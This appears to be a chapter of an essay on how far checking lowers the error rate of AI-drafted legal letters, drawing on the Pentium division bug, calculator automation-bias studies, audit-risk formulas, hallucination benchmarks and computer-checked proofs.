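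Publishing results reduces the need to trust any single checker, because a stranger may expose a false report. The firm must publish enough for a stranger to repeat the check. An outside lawyer can't check theate claim "Our letters are 98 per cent accurate" on its own. If the firm published 100 letters with the names removed, along with the reviewer's verdict on each, any employment lawyer could repeat a few of the reviews. Readers would still have to trust whoever chose the 100. The firm could address this by numbering all its letters at the end of the month and then using a public lottery draw to choose which ones to publish. But somebody has to check them, and a small firm's letters may attract no readers.

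Exact checks require much less trust. Anyone can add up a column of figures again, and software can verify each step of a formal mathematical proof. But these checks need a precise definition of what counts as correct, and a person has to judge whether that definition captures what matters. An exact check could have confirmed that Horizon's entries added up to its totals even when the entries did not match the cash in the till. A simple program could confirm that a sentence quoted in the firm's letter appears in the current statute. A lawyer would still have to judge whether the sentence applies to a waiter on a seasonal contract, and the café owner would have to trust the lawyer's answer.

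## What our trust in calculators shows

Almost nobody repeats a calculator's division by hand, and it would be odd to call this careless. Defenders of AI can ask why people should treat a language model differently, since most users understand neither machine. Ryan would answer that people rely on calculators without trusting them. A reliabilist would point to the calculator's success rate, and a sceptic would ask who tested it. All three may be right about calculators, but people have several reasons for leaving a calculator unchecked, and not all of them apply to a language model.

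### Why people can leave a calculator unchecked

Arithmetic has an exact definition of the right answer. Even when a division does not come out evenly, a rule determines what the machine should return. Most computers follow IEEE 754, a standard the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers issued in 1985. It defines how machines store numbers in binary and requires addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots to give the exact result, rounded by a stated rule to a number the machine can store. One third, for example, becomes the nearest 64-bit number, which matches it to about 16 digits. Some odd-looking results are correct under this rule. In 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 plus 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, because neither number has an exact binary form. Harrison (2007), in *Floating-Point Verification*, notes that the standard specifies many operations almost completely.

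Machines from competing makers should therefore return the same digits for the same division, today and next year. (The standard does not fix the order in which a program adds a list of numbers, so rounding could still change the outputs in the Thinking Machines experiment.) A chip with a design fault will make the same error whenever it gets the same numbers, so a user can report the error and someone else can reproduce it.

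People can also test a calculator in seconds without knowing how it divides. In an introduction to Coe's *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*, Andrew Schulman divides 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 on a cheap pocket calculator and gets 1.3338204. He multiplies the result by 3,145,727 and gets 4,195,834.8, which is only 0.2 too low.

Finally, the maker answers for faults. The other reasons also involve organisations, though less obviously, because a committee wrote the standard and engineers tested the chips against it. Most users have never read the standard or tested a chip. They depend on other people having done so, much as Goldberg says people depend on the norms behind a thermometer.

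### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 these arrangements failed for a time. Intel had designed its Pentium chip to divide about twice as fast as the previous model. At each step, the chip used a table to guess the next two binary digits of the answer, and it could correct small errors at the next step. Gwennap, in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, explains that the designers had accidentally left out five of the table's entries. Most divisions never needed them, and Intel estimated that one in nine billion random pairs of numbers would give an inaccurate result, usually only in the later digits. The chip gave no warning when this happened. In the worst known case, Schulman's division, a flawed Pentium gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

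Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found the fault because he did not rely on any single calculation. He was studying twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. He used several computers, calculated the main sums by two methods, and compared his counts of primes with published values. Nicely (2011) recounts in *Pentium FDIV flaw* that one count differed from the published value on 13 June 1994. He spent the summer searching his program and found an error in the software that translated it for the machine, which seemed to explain the problem. But in October his Pentium's results still differed from those of an older computer. He traced the difference to one pair of primes, then reproduced it on a second Pentium, in another programming language, in a spreadsheet, and on a display model in an office supply shop.

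Intel's engineers had already found the fault in their own tests that summer and were preparing a corrected chip, but the company had not told its customers. Nicely called Intel's technical support on 24 October. Six days later, still without a proper answer, he emailed people who had access to other Pentiums. Others soon confirmed the error, and a German user posted two dozen more numbers that triggered it. From that list, Tim Coe, a chip designer in California, worked out how the Pentium must divide and predicted the worst case. He did not own a Pentium, so he drove to a computer shop to test his prediction, according to MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited*.

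Intel's customers could show a journalist the fault in their chips in under a minute, but sub-postmasters could not go into a shop and test Horizon there, or check its totals against another machine's.

Intel was dismissive at first. A spokesman said that the flaw "doesn't even qualify as an errata", and a manager called Nicely "the most extreme user", according to Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine. Intel initially replaced chips only for people it thought needed a replacement. It estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would get an inaccurate result once every 27,000 years. IBM, which sold Pentium computers but also made competing chips, estimated once every 24 days and stopped shipping the computers. Gwennap considers IBM's estimate indefensible because it assumed millions of different divisions a day, whereas recalculating a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same ones. Nicely also thought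 Intel's estimate was closer to the truth.

On 20 December 1994, Intel apologised and offered a free replacement to any owner who asked (Intel, 1994). Intel's 1994 annual report records a pre-tax charge of $475 million, which covered replacements and unsold chips, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995).

Intel was probably right that most users were in little danger, but its customers still had a reasonable complaint. Gwennap calculates that an engineer who ran 100 million divisions a day could get a wrong result every three months. Only the engineer would know whether the result was for a bridge or a classroom exercise, and Intel had withheld the information she needed to decide what to do. The law firm would be doing something similar if it knew that its letters on seasonal workers were often wrong and kept quiet because most clients have permanent staff.

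The bug also changed how Intel checked its designs. Testing can cover only a tiny share of possible divisions. By Nicely's count there are about 2 × 10<sup>47</sup> pairs of numbers, so a machine that tested a billion pairs a second would need far longer than the age of the universe. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a design gives the right result for every input, and software checks the proof. This is possible for division because IEEE 754 defines the right result precisely. Intel engineers Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) say the company has focused on such proofs since the 1994 bug. In *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues describe using proof as the main check on the part of the later Core i7 chip that carries out instructions. They dropped coverage-driven testing, which tries to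 exercise as much of a design's behaviour as possible.

Even a proof does not guarantee that a particular chip works. Harrison points out that the proof applies to a mathematical model of the system, and the chip may differ from the model. Nicely encountered more than fifty other machine errors after 1994, from causes such as faulty memory. He advises people to do a calculation in two entirely different ways if it could affect someone's life.

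### What users notice

Nicely says that about a million people had used Pentiums for over a year without any of them noticing the fault. He concludes that either the error was harmless to almost everyone or almost all users were careless. We can't tell which from this bug, because its errors were so small and rare. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) tested whether people notice larger errors.

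The researchers told students that they were trying out a tutoring program and gave them an on-screen calculator programmed to give wrong answers to certain problems. Of the 482 students in the three studies, 120 had a calculator that worked correctly, for comparison. A student counted as suspicious on a problem if she entered the calculation again or typed in the right answer instead of the one displayed. The percentages below cover only students who used the calculator on that problem. The last column comes from the third study, in which students who did well could win a gift card.

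| Problem | Right answer | Calculator's answer | Suspicious, no prize | Suspicious, prize offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 60 | 21% | not tested |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 7% | not tested |
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 114 | 61% | 55% |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 15% | 30% |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 58% | 39% |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26% | 38% |

In the first study, 120 students used a calculator whose wrong answers were 15 per cent too high, and only four mentioned any suspicion when the researchers asked for feedback at the end. A comparison across the studies suggests that the size of the error alone made no significant difference. Students seemed to do much better when the wrong answers were 120 per cent too high, but the improvement came mainly from those who saw the problems in concrete form. Some students had to subtract 1942 from 1994, while others had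 to say how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994. The calculator's answer was 114, which people know is an unlikely age for a grandmother.

Students with better number skills were more likely to become suspicious in all three studies, though they were no less likely to use the calculator. The prize did not make students more suspicious overall, although those offered it scored higher on the tests of number skills. The prize was only a chance of a $5 gift card, so people with more at stake might be more careful. Each student saw at most four wrong answers, all on simple problems. The exact percentages would probably differ elsewhere.

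Still, the results make it hard to believe that calculators are safe because users catch their mistakes. The students' confidence was reasonable in ordinary life, since nearly every calculator they had used was accurate. But when the researchers made the calculators inaccurate, most of that confidence remained. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's advice with too little scrutiny automation bias. The main justification for trusting calculators must therefore be the work of standards committees, engineers and people like Nicely.

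The café owner would be in a weaker position than the students, because a wrong notice period is more likely to look plausible, like 648, than obviously wrong, like 114. If the letter told her to give the waiter 114 weeks' notice, she would probably telephone the firm. But "thirty days" looks just as sensible as "sixty days", and she has no quick way to work out which is right.

### A language model compared with a calculator

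The largest difference between a calculator and an AI model is how precisely we can specify the right answers. The law usually settles how much notice a waiter must get, but nobody has written a document that gives the right answer to every question a client might ask, however she words it. On some questions, such as whether a dismissal would be fair, competent lawyers disagree. Engineers cannot prove that a model always gives the right answer without a precise definition of one, so they can only test it on samples.

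Software can make a model repeat its output by fixing the random draws. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) point out in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* that the repeated output is still only one sample from the model's possible outputs. In one experiment, they had three models judge answers to test questions 100 times, changing only the starting point of the random draws. Agreement among the three ranged from 17 per cent on one run to 100 per cent on another. Someone who had fixed the starting point would have seen only one of these runs and might have thought the result was stable. These were older models, and newer ones may vary less.

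A model's errors are also harder to isolate than a chip's. Once Coe and others understood the Pentium fault, they helped write software that checked for dangerous divisors before each division. When it found one, it multiplied both numbers by 15/16, which avoided the missing entries without changing the answer, so the flawed chips could divide accurately. The law firm might discover that its model does badly on seasonal contracts and send those questions straight to a lawyer. But the firm cannot list every question on which the model fails, and it has no reason to expect that rewording a question in some standard way would fix the error.

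A person can check a calculator's division in seconds by multiplying back, but checking a model's letter properly can take almost as long as writing it, because the checker has to find the current statute, read the waiter's contract and decide which rule applies. A firm that uses a model to save this work has a financial reason to skip the check.

Chip makers and model developers also answer for different things. A wrong quotient was a defect because Intel had sold a chip that was supposed to divide correctly. One wrong letter does not prove that a model is defective, because nobody expects every answer to be right. The café owner can still hold the law firm responsible for its advice, but to make a similar complaint against the developer, someone would probably have to show that the model is wrong too often, which takes more than the single example Nicely needed. An error rate of 2 per cent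 on notice periods would be 180 million times the rate that Intel gave for random divisions.

### Models that use calculators

The gap narrows when a model uses ordinary software to do the arithmetic. Many systems let a model send a calculation to a calculator, or write a short program and have it run, then include the result in its answer. Suppose the law gives a waiter one week's notice for each full year of work. The model could write a program that counts the years between two dates, and the count would be as dependable as any other computer arithmetic. An employee could also rerun the program and get the same number.

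But the model still chooses the calculation. It might use the date the waiter signed the contract instead of the date he started, or apply a rule that does not cover seasonal staff. In either case, the result would be wrong even though the program made no arithmetic error. The model could also miscopy the result into the letter.

LaCour and colleagues found the same problem in people. In their second and third studies, they asked students to simplify −5.25<sup>2</sup> with a calculator that worked correctly on this problem. The right answer is −27.5625, because the square applies only to 5.25 and the minus sign comes afterwards. Only 16 of 242 students got it right. Most students squared 5.25 correctly but wrongly decided that two minus signs cancelled out. Even a perfect calculator could not help them, because they had misunderstood what −5.25<sup>2</sup> means.

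When the system runs code, the employee therefore no longer needs to check the arithmetic, but she should check the dates and the rule used in the calculation. This can save her a lot of time if the system displays them separately. If the letter contains only the final figure, she has to reconstruct the calculation, and the figure's precision may lead her to trust it more than she should.

### Instrument readings or testimony

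A calculator displays a number, but a language model writes sentences that look like statements from a person. Philosophers call what someone tells us testimony. Believing testimony differs from believing an instrument because a speaker can be honest or dishonest and can take responsibility for what they said. If a model's output is like an instrument reading, the café owner needs evidence that it varies with the facts, but if it is testimony, she may also be able to rely on the speaker's word.

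Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, argues that a conversational AI fits neither the category of instruments nor that of testimony. Theories of instruments deal with signs, such as the needle of a fuel gauge, which moves because of the amount of fuel in the tank. They cover whether the gauge works and whether the driver can see it properly, but not the content of sentences, which may be sexist or misleading as well as false. Testimony, on the usual view, requires a speaker who intends to tell someone something, is responsible for its truth and can be trusted. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls automated railway announcements fake testimony. Freiman also denies that a model passes on the testimony of the people who wrote its training text, because they did not intend to tell the user anything.

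Christopher Green, another philosopher, thinks that machines can give testimony, partly because a person uses the same mental abilities to believe a machine's statement as to believe a human being's. Freiman replies that this would blur the difference between humans and machines, and proposes a third category, "technology-based beliefs", for beliefs based on words from a non-human source. This category fits chatbots, but it does not help anyone decide when to believe one. Iizuka (2024) similarly objects in *Taking It Not at Face Value* that Freiman gives no conditions under which such beliefs would be justified.

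Iizuka looks instead at what the user does with the output. Users who accept the output at face value treat the model as a testifier, while users who interpret the output treat the model as an instrument. Iizuka keeps a clock ten minutes fast to avoid being late. When it shows 1:55, Iizuka believes it is 1:45. The clock is always wrong but still useful, because its error is stable. A clock that was sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast would be useless. Similarly, ChatGPT often translated "defeat", a technical term in philosophy, with the Japanese word for losing a battle or a lawsuit, and a translator who knew this could correct it each time. People can learn such quirks by asking a model the same thing repeatedly, which would be rude to do to a person, and can share what they learn.

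The employee who reads 1,000 drafts a month can use the model in this way. If she knows that it tends to omit the exception for seasonal workers, the exception's absence from a draft is little evidence that it doesn't apply, so she looks it up. The café owner cannot do the same with one letter, but the firm that sends it intends her to believe it and takes responsibility for it. The sentence "the notice period is thirty days" can therefore be an instrument reading to the employee and testimony to the café owner. Hawley, who compares an organisation's statements to readings from a machine, would probably object to calling the firm's letter testimony. If the model answered the café owner directly, with no firm behind it, she would have only something that looked like testimony.

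Iizuka also considers users who accept a model's answers unless they seem false. Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time and a user judges both true and false answers correctly 90 per cent of the time. The share of accepted answers that are true is then 0.6 × 0.9 ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), or about 93 per cent. Iizuka admits that nobody knows whether people can filter AI output so well, and the calculator experiments suggest that they often cannot. When the calculator gave 60 instead of 52, students questioned 21 per cent of the wrong answers, and with a calculator that worked correctly they rechecked about 2 per cent of the right ones. If users questioned the model's answers at these rates and rejected every one they questioned, only about 65 per cent of the answers they accepted would be true.

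### Where the analogy could be extended

The comparison with calculators justifies leaving some parts of a letter unchecked, as long as the firm arranges the work so that those parts resemble arithmetic. Ordinary software can count the waiter's years of service. An employment lawyer could put the rules for common contracts in a table, which would serve as the firm's own small specification. The model could then draft the explanation around figures it had not generated. Questions outside the table would still need a lawyer.

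The firm could also make its mistakes easier to reproduce by keeping the question, instructions, documents and exact model version behind each letter. An outsider could then rerun a bad case many times to find out whether the error was rare or frequent. The developer would have to keep old versions available for this to work. It would also have to tell its customers about the weaknesses it found, which Intel did not do in the summer of 1994.

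Even with these measures, no standard will define good legal advice as completely as IEEE 754 defines division. So someone at the firm would still have to judge whether the table's rule applies to a waiter who works summers and the occasional winter weekend.

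## How much checking lowers the rate of error

Anyone who judges whether a rule covers a waiter on an unusual contract will sometimes be wrong. The number of wrong letters that reach clients depends on how often the model's drafts are wrong, how often the check lets a wrong draft through, and how often it stops a correct one.

### The arithmetic of one check

Call the model's error rate e and the check's miss rate m. The false-rejection rate, f, is the share of right drafts that the check stops. Out of all drafts, a share em is wrong and gets through, while a share (1 − e)(1 − f) is right and gets through. The residual error is the wrong part of everything released:

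residual error = em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − f))

Suppose 50 of the firm's 1,000 monthly drafts are wrong, so e is 5 per cent, and the employee also stops 5 per cent of the right ones. If she misses 20 per cent of the wrong drafts, ten wrong letters go out with about 900 right ones, so about 1.1 per cent of the released letters are wrong. If she misses 70 per cent, 35 wrong letters go out and the residual error is about 3.7 per cent. In both cases the firm can truthfully tell its clients that an employee checks every letter.

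The same calculation is simpler in odds. Before the check, the odds that a draft is wrong are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The check multiplies these odds by m / (1 − f). With a miss rate of 20 per cent, the multiplier is about 0.21, which lowers the odds to roughly 1 to 90. With a miss rate of 70 per cent, it is about 0.74, which lowers them only to roughly 1 to 26.

A check can also catch many errors without lowering the rate of error. An employee who rejected 40 per cent of all drafts at random would stop 40 per cent of the wrong ones. But m and 1 − f would both be 60 per cent, so the multiplier would be 1 and 5 per cent of the released letters would still be wrong. A client therefore needs to know how many correct drafts a firm's reviewers rejected, as well as how many mistakes they caught.

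The firm must still answer the clients whose drafts the employee stopped. At a miss rate of 20 per cent she stops about 88 drafts, more than half of which were right. If a lawyer rewrites them and gets 2 per cent wrong, this adds about two wrong letters, making 12 in 1,000. Rerunning the model until she accepts a draft would be cheaper, but it can undo the check. Suppose the model gets the same 50 questions wrong every time, and the employee has a fresh 20 per cent chance of missing the mistake in each new draft. If the firm keeps trying, a wrong draft will eventually pass for all 50 questions, and the residual error will return to 5 per cent.

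### Why the model's own error rate still matters

If the check stays the same, a worse model results in worse letters. The table shows the residual error for three models, assuming that the employee stops 5 per cent of correct drafts.

| Model's error rate | Residual error, 20% missed | Residual error, 70% missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 15.6% |

A fairly good check on the worst of these models gives the same result as no check on the middle one. The Colombian legal tests are a stronger example, because the weaker model there cited a correct provision only 23.1 per cent of the time and the stronger one 90.3 per cent. Checking could make the weaker model's citations as accurate as the stronger model's unchecked ones, but only if the employee missed no more than about 3 per cent of the wrong ones.

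The number of wrong drafts that reach the employee depends partly on what the model does when it doesn't have the answer. If it writes "I don't know", she sees that at once and can answer the question herself. If it guesses, the draft looks like any other, so she has to find it by checking.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests how often models guess. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields that include law, health and software, and the questions are hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. The models get no documents or search tools. Their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. Another model then marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect responses divided by the number that were not fully correct.

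Leading models differ widely on this measure. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs the test, reported a rate of 51 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, down from 92 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Its November report, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, gives 59 per cent for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The lowest rates in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the company's October revision of the test, are 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for its Gemini 4 Carbon. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, so figures from before and after it are not strictly comparable.

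The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right, so a rate of 51 per cent does not mean that half its answers are wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers in the October version, 68 per cent. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, was 46, so it must have answered about 22 per cent wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11 per cent imply that it got about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong, and left the other 36 per cent unanswered or partly answered.

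Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but it would also give a reviewer more errors to catch. Leaving aside partly correct answers, about 24 per cent of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with about 7 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. If an employee checked both models' answers, missing 20 per cent of the wrong ones and rejecting 5 per cent of the right ones, about 6 per cent of the approved answers from Fable 5.1 would be wrong, and under 2 per cent of those from Carbon. But Carbon would leave many more questions unanswered, and someone would have to deal with them. A firm with plenty of lawyers might therefore prefer Carbon, while a firm with few might be tempted by Fable 5.1.

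These percentages do not predict how many of the firm's letters would be wrong. Jackson and colleagues chose difficult questions on purpose and made the models answer from memory, whereas a sensible firm would give its model the current statutes. A low error rate also doesn't show that a model knows much, because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. In an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest error rate, at 1 per cent.

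Developers may also use "hallucination rate" to mean something else. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent and then changed the figure, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). A spokesperson said that OpenAI had corrected its numbers to give the best estimate of how the available model performs. The gap between 4.2 and 51 per cent is far too large to be noise, so the two tests probably measured different things. A deployer needs to know the numerator and denominator of a developer's figure before using it in the formula for e.

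### What a clean run of tests can establish

The firm could measure the error rate in its own letters instead of relying on figures from elsewhere. If a lawyer thoroughly rechecks 300 released letters and finds no mistakes, the error rate could still be one in 200, because a firm with that rate would have about a 22 per cent chance of the same result.

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen letters are all correct is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Statisticians usually set the upper limit for p at the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 gives p close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the rule of three. After 300 letters without an error, the firm can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is under 1 per cent. To say that the rate is under 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 letters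 without an error.

The 95 per cent describes the method. A firm whose true error rate is 1 per cent or more has at most about a 5 per cent chance of finding no mistakes in 300 letters. So if 100 firms with error rates of 1 per cent each ran this test, about five would pass, and those five would be the most likely to advertise their results.

One mistake in the sample raises the number of letters needed to claim an error rate "under 1 per cent" from 300 to about 475. The 100 letters that the firm samples each month could support no claim stronger than "under 3 per cent", even if all of them were right.

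At ten minutes a letter, rechecking 300 letters takes 50 hours, which a small firm could manage. Rechecking 30,000 takes 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. The firm would also need two and a half years to send that many letters, and the developer would almost certainly have replaced the model by then. The rule assumes that the model stays the same throughout, and clean results from an old version are weak evidence about a new one.

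The rule also assumes that the firm picks its sample at random from the kind of letters it will keep sending. If the office manager chooses tidy-looking files, the result applies only to files like those. The mix of questions and their correct answers also have to stay the same. A test in January would include few seasonal contracts, so it could not support a claim about the letters the firm sends in June. A change in the law can make last month's right answer wrong even if the model stays the same.

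Finally, the bound assumes that the lawyer who rechecks the letters finds every mistake, which is unlikely. If she misses a share m of them, the bound becomes roughly 3 / (n(1 − m)). If she finds no mistakes in 300 letters, the firm can conclude only that the error rate is under 1.25 per cent if she misses 20 per cent of mistakes, or under 3.3 per cent if she misses 70 per cent. A firm will learn very little if it rechecks its letters as hurriedly as it approves them.

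### Testing the procedures instead of the letters

Company auditors have a similar problem, because they cannot recheck every transaction. They divide their time between testing the company's controls and testing its figures directly. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees audits of listed companies, defines audit risk in its standard *AS 1101* as the risk that an auditor gives the wrong opinion when the accounts contain a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter.

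Audit risk depends on three other risks. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to material misstatement before anyone considers the controls. Control risk is the risk that the company's own controls will fail to prevent such a misstatement or catch it in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's own tests will miss it. The PCAOB says that the higher the risk of misstatement, the lower the detection risk must be, but it does not give a formula. TSCPA's *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement*, from an American society of accountants, describes the risk of misstatement as the product of inherent and control risk. Fieldguide's *Audit risk*, a page by an audit software company, gives the full version that accountants learn:

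audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose an outside auditor must say whether more than 3 per cent of the law firm's letters in a month are wrong, and wants an audit risk of no more than 5 per cent. From what she knows of the model, she puts the inherent risk at 80 per cent, meaning that the unchecked drafts would probably exceed the limit. After looking at the timesheets and watching some of the employee's review, she concludes that there is a 25 per cent chance that the review fails to bring the errors below the limit. The risk of misstatement is therefore 0.8 × 0.25, or 20 per cent, and she can accept a detection risk of 25 per cent, because 0.2 × 0.25 is 5 per cent.

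If she had not tested the review, she would have to set control risk at 100 per cent. The risk of misstatement would then be 80 per cent, and her detection risk could be no more than 6.25 per cent. By the same reasoning as in the rule of three, she would need about 92 clean letters instead of 46. At ten minutes a letter, testing the review saves her nearly eight hours of rechecking, so it is worth doing if it takes less time than that.

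The audit model is probably most useful for AI in how it treats untested controls. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors who want to assume that a control works need evidence from testing it. By the same rule, a bank or hospital that says "a human reviews every output" could not count this as a working control until someone had tested whether the reviewer catches errors. People who defend AI systems by pointing to human oversight often skip this step.

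The formula is less precise than it looks. The 80 and 25 per cent in the example are the auditor's judgements, and a client who wanted a cheaper audit might press her to lower them. Multiplying also assumes that her tests do not tend to miss the same errors as the employee's review, which may be untrue if she and the employee use the same outdated statute book. A low audit risk also does not mean a low error rate, since in the example 3 per cent of the letters could be wrong even if the auditor's opinion was correct.

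More testing does not remove every risk either. Fieldguide notes that an auditor who tests every item avoids the risk of an unlucky sample but can still test for the wrong thing. For instance, an auditor could check every quotation in the firm's letters against the statute and pass letters that accurately quoted the wrong section. The PCAOB also warns of risks that affect the accounts as a whole, such as weak controls that let managers manipulate the figures. Doubling the sample would not help much if the firm's managers had edited the files before the auditor arrived.

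### What a check costs

If the employee needs ten minutes to verify a letter that a lawyer could write in fifteen, the model saves the firm only five minutes.

Kalai and colleagues argue that producing a valid answer is in some sense harder than judging whether a given answer is valid, because producing one implicitly requires judging every candidate. This gives some reason to think that a model checking an answer could catch mistakes it would make when writing one. But their argument is about how often errors occur, not how long the work takes.

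Even a slow check can be worth its cost when errors are common and expensive. If the employee's time costs £60 an hour, checking 1,000 letters costs £10,000. With an error rate of 5 per cent and a miss rate of 20 per cent, she catches 40 wrong letters. If each would have cost a client £5,000, the check prevents £200,000 of losses. If a better model made an error in one letter in 1,000, the check would still cost £10,000 but would prevent only £4,000 of losses. Ignoring the cost of wrongly stopped drafts, the check pays for itself only if the model's error rate is above 0.25 per cent.

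The firm, like its insurer, pays only for mistakes that clients discover. If one wrong letter in ten leads to a claim, each error that the employee catches saves the firm £500 on average, and the check no longer pays for itself once the error rate falls below 2.5 per cent. At error rates between 0.25 and 2.5 per cent, a firm that considers only its own costs will drop a check that its clients would want it to keep. As models improve, more firms will probably enter this range, and their clients will then depend more on the model than they did when it was worse.

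Firms will want to use a second model to check drafts because it can read one for a few pence. But its verdict can vary randomly between runs, and Schroeder and Wood-Doughty note that even a consistent judge can be consistently wrong. To measure how often an AI checker misses errors, a firm therefore has to run it on many letters whose correct answers are known, rather than repeatedly on one letter.

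Another way to save money is to check only the doubtful letters. This requires an estimate of the probability that each letter is right. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) shows how high that probability should be before anyone uses an output unchecked. The threshold is the benefit of holding back a wrong output, divided by the sum of that benefit and the benefit of releasing a right one. Suppose again that a solicitor who is always right charges £150 and that a wrong letter costs £5,000. Releasing a right letter saves the £150 fee, and holding back a wrong one saves £4,850 after the fee. The threshold is therefore 4,850 / (150 + 4,850), or 97 per cent. If a wrong letter cost only £500, the threshold would be 70 per cent.

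For this to work, the estimates must differ between good and bad letters, and calibration does not guarantee that they do. If 95 per cent of drafts are right, a program that puts "95 per cent" on every draft is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold of 97 per cent would send all of them to the solicitor. Subramani and colleagues try to do better by training a small classifier on the numbers inside the model while it writes. On tasks in which models had to call software tools, the best version of their method averaged 0.88 across six models, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.53 for the probability that the model assigned to its own output. The gain over simpler corrections was negligible on summaries of scientific papers. A firm that rents a model usually cannot see its internal numbers, so the firm would need the developer to offer such a score.

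### Outputs that a small program can check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes a while, but anyone who sees 83 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication. The check is equally reliable whether the numbers came from a professor or from a program that guesses at random.

Mathematical proofs can have this property if they are written in a formal language. A program called a proof checker accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. Checking a proof this way doesn't require finding it or understanding why it works, so the core of the checker can be short enough for experts to read in full. Anyone who doubts the result can check the proof again on another computer or with a checker that other people wrote.

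AI systems used this approach in 2026 on one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the equations give infinite speeds. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof of blow-up with no outside force. They relied heavily on AI, and their proof also has a version that a computer can check, according to Terence Tao's post *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

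To know whether these theorems are true, a reader has to trust only the checking program and the wording of the theorems, not the 10,000 agents, the companies that built them or the people who directed them. The agents could have made any number of mistakes, but the checker would have rejected any proof that contained one.

The wording of the formal statement matters. The September and November results could both appear under the headline "Fluid equations can blow up", but they are different theorems, because only the first allows an outside force. The checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a mathematician has to confirm that the statement's definitions of a fluid, a force and a blow-up mean what other mathematicians mean by them. If one condition is missing, the statement might be true but of no interest. Checking the statement is still a much smaller job than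 reading the proof, because the statement is far shorter.

A proof checker also cannot establish who deserves the credit. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. To settle this, people would have to examine records and decide whom to believe, as in any other dispute about what an organisation did.

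In the law firm's letters, only the quotations and the sums could ever have such a check.

### When the choice of model stops mattering

If a check has a miss rate of zero, no wrong answers get through, whatever the model's error rate. The choice of model then affects only the cost of getting a right answer. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of being right and the check never rejects a right answer, the firm needs ten attempts on average. With a model that is right one time in 1,000, it needs 1,000 attempts on average, which may be acceptable if attempts and checks cost almost nothing. It was practical for OpenAI to run 10,000 agents on one problem partly because nobody had to read their failures.

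Checking makes a model's output reliable only if the miss rate is zero or extremely small compared with the model's success rate. Suppose a check misses one wrong answer in 1,000, which would be superb for a human reviewer, and a firm uses it to filter a model that is right only one time in 1,000. In a million attempts, the model produces 1,000 right answers and 999,000 wrong ones. The check passes all the right answers and 999 of the wrong ones, so about half of what it releases is wrong. The same check on a model that is right 95 per cent of the time would leave about one wrong answer in 19,000. This difference matters for people who plan to generate thousands of candidates with a cheap model and keep whatever passes.

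The miss rate also depends on the mistakes themselves, since some are harder to see than others. The students with faulty calculators were much quicker to question a grandmother aged 114 than one aged 60. Suppose the firm switches to a model whose drafts are wrong 2 per cent of the time instead of 5, but whose mistakes are so plausible that the employee misses 60 per cent of them instead of 20. The residual error rises from 1.1 to about 1.3 per cent, so the firm sends out slightly worse letters despite using a better model. It would notice only if it measured the miss rate again after the change.

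A check also has to come before the harm. The employee can stop a letter before it reaches the café owner, but if the firm lets an AI agent email clients or file documents with a court on its own, a reviewer who reads the log the next morning is too late to stop a mistake. Clients then receive mistakes at the model's own error rate, however good the reviewer is.

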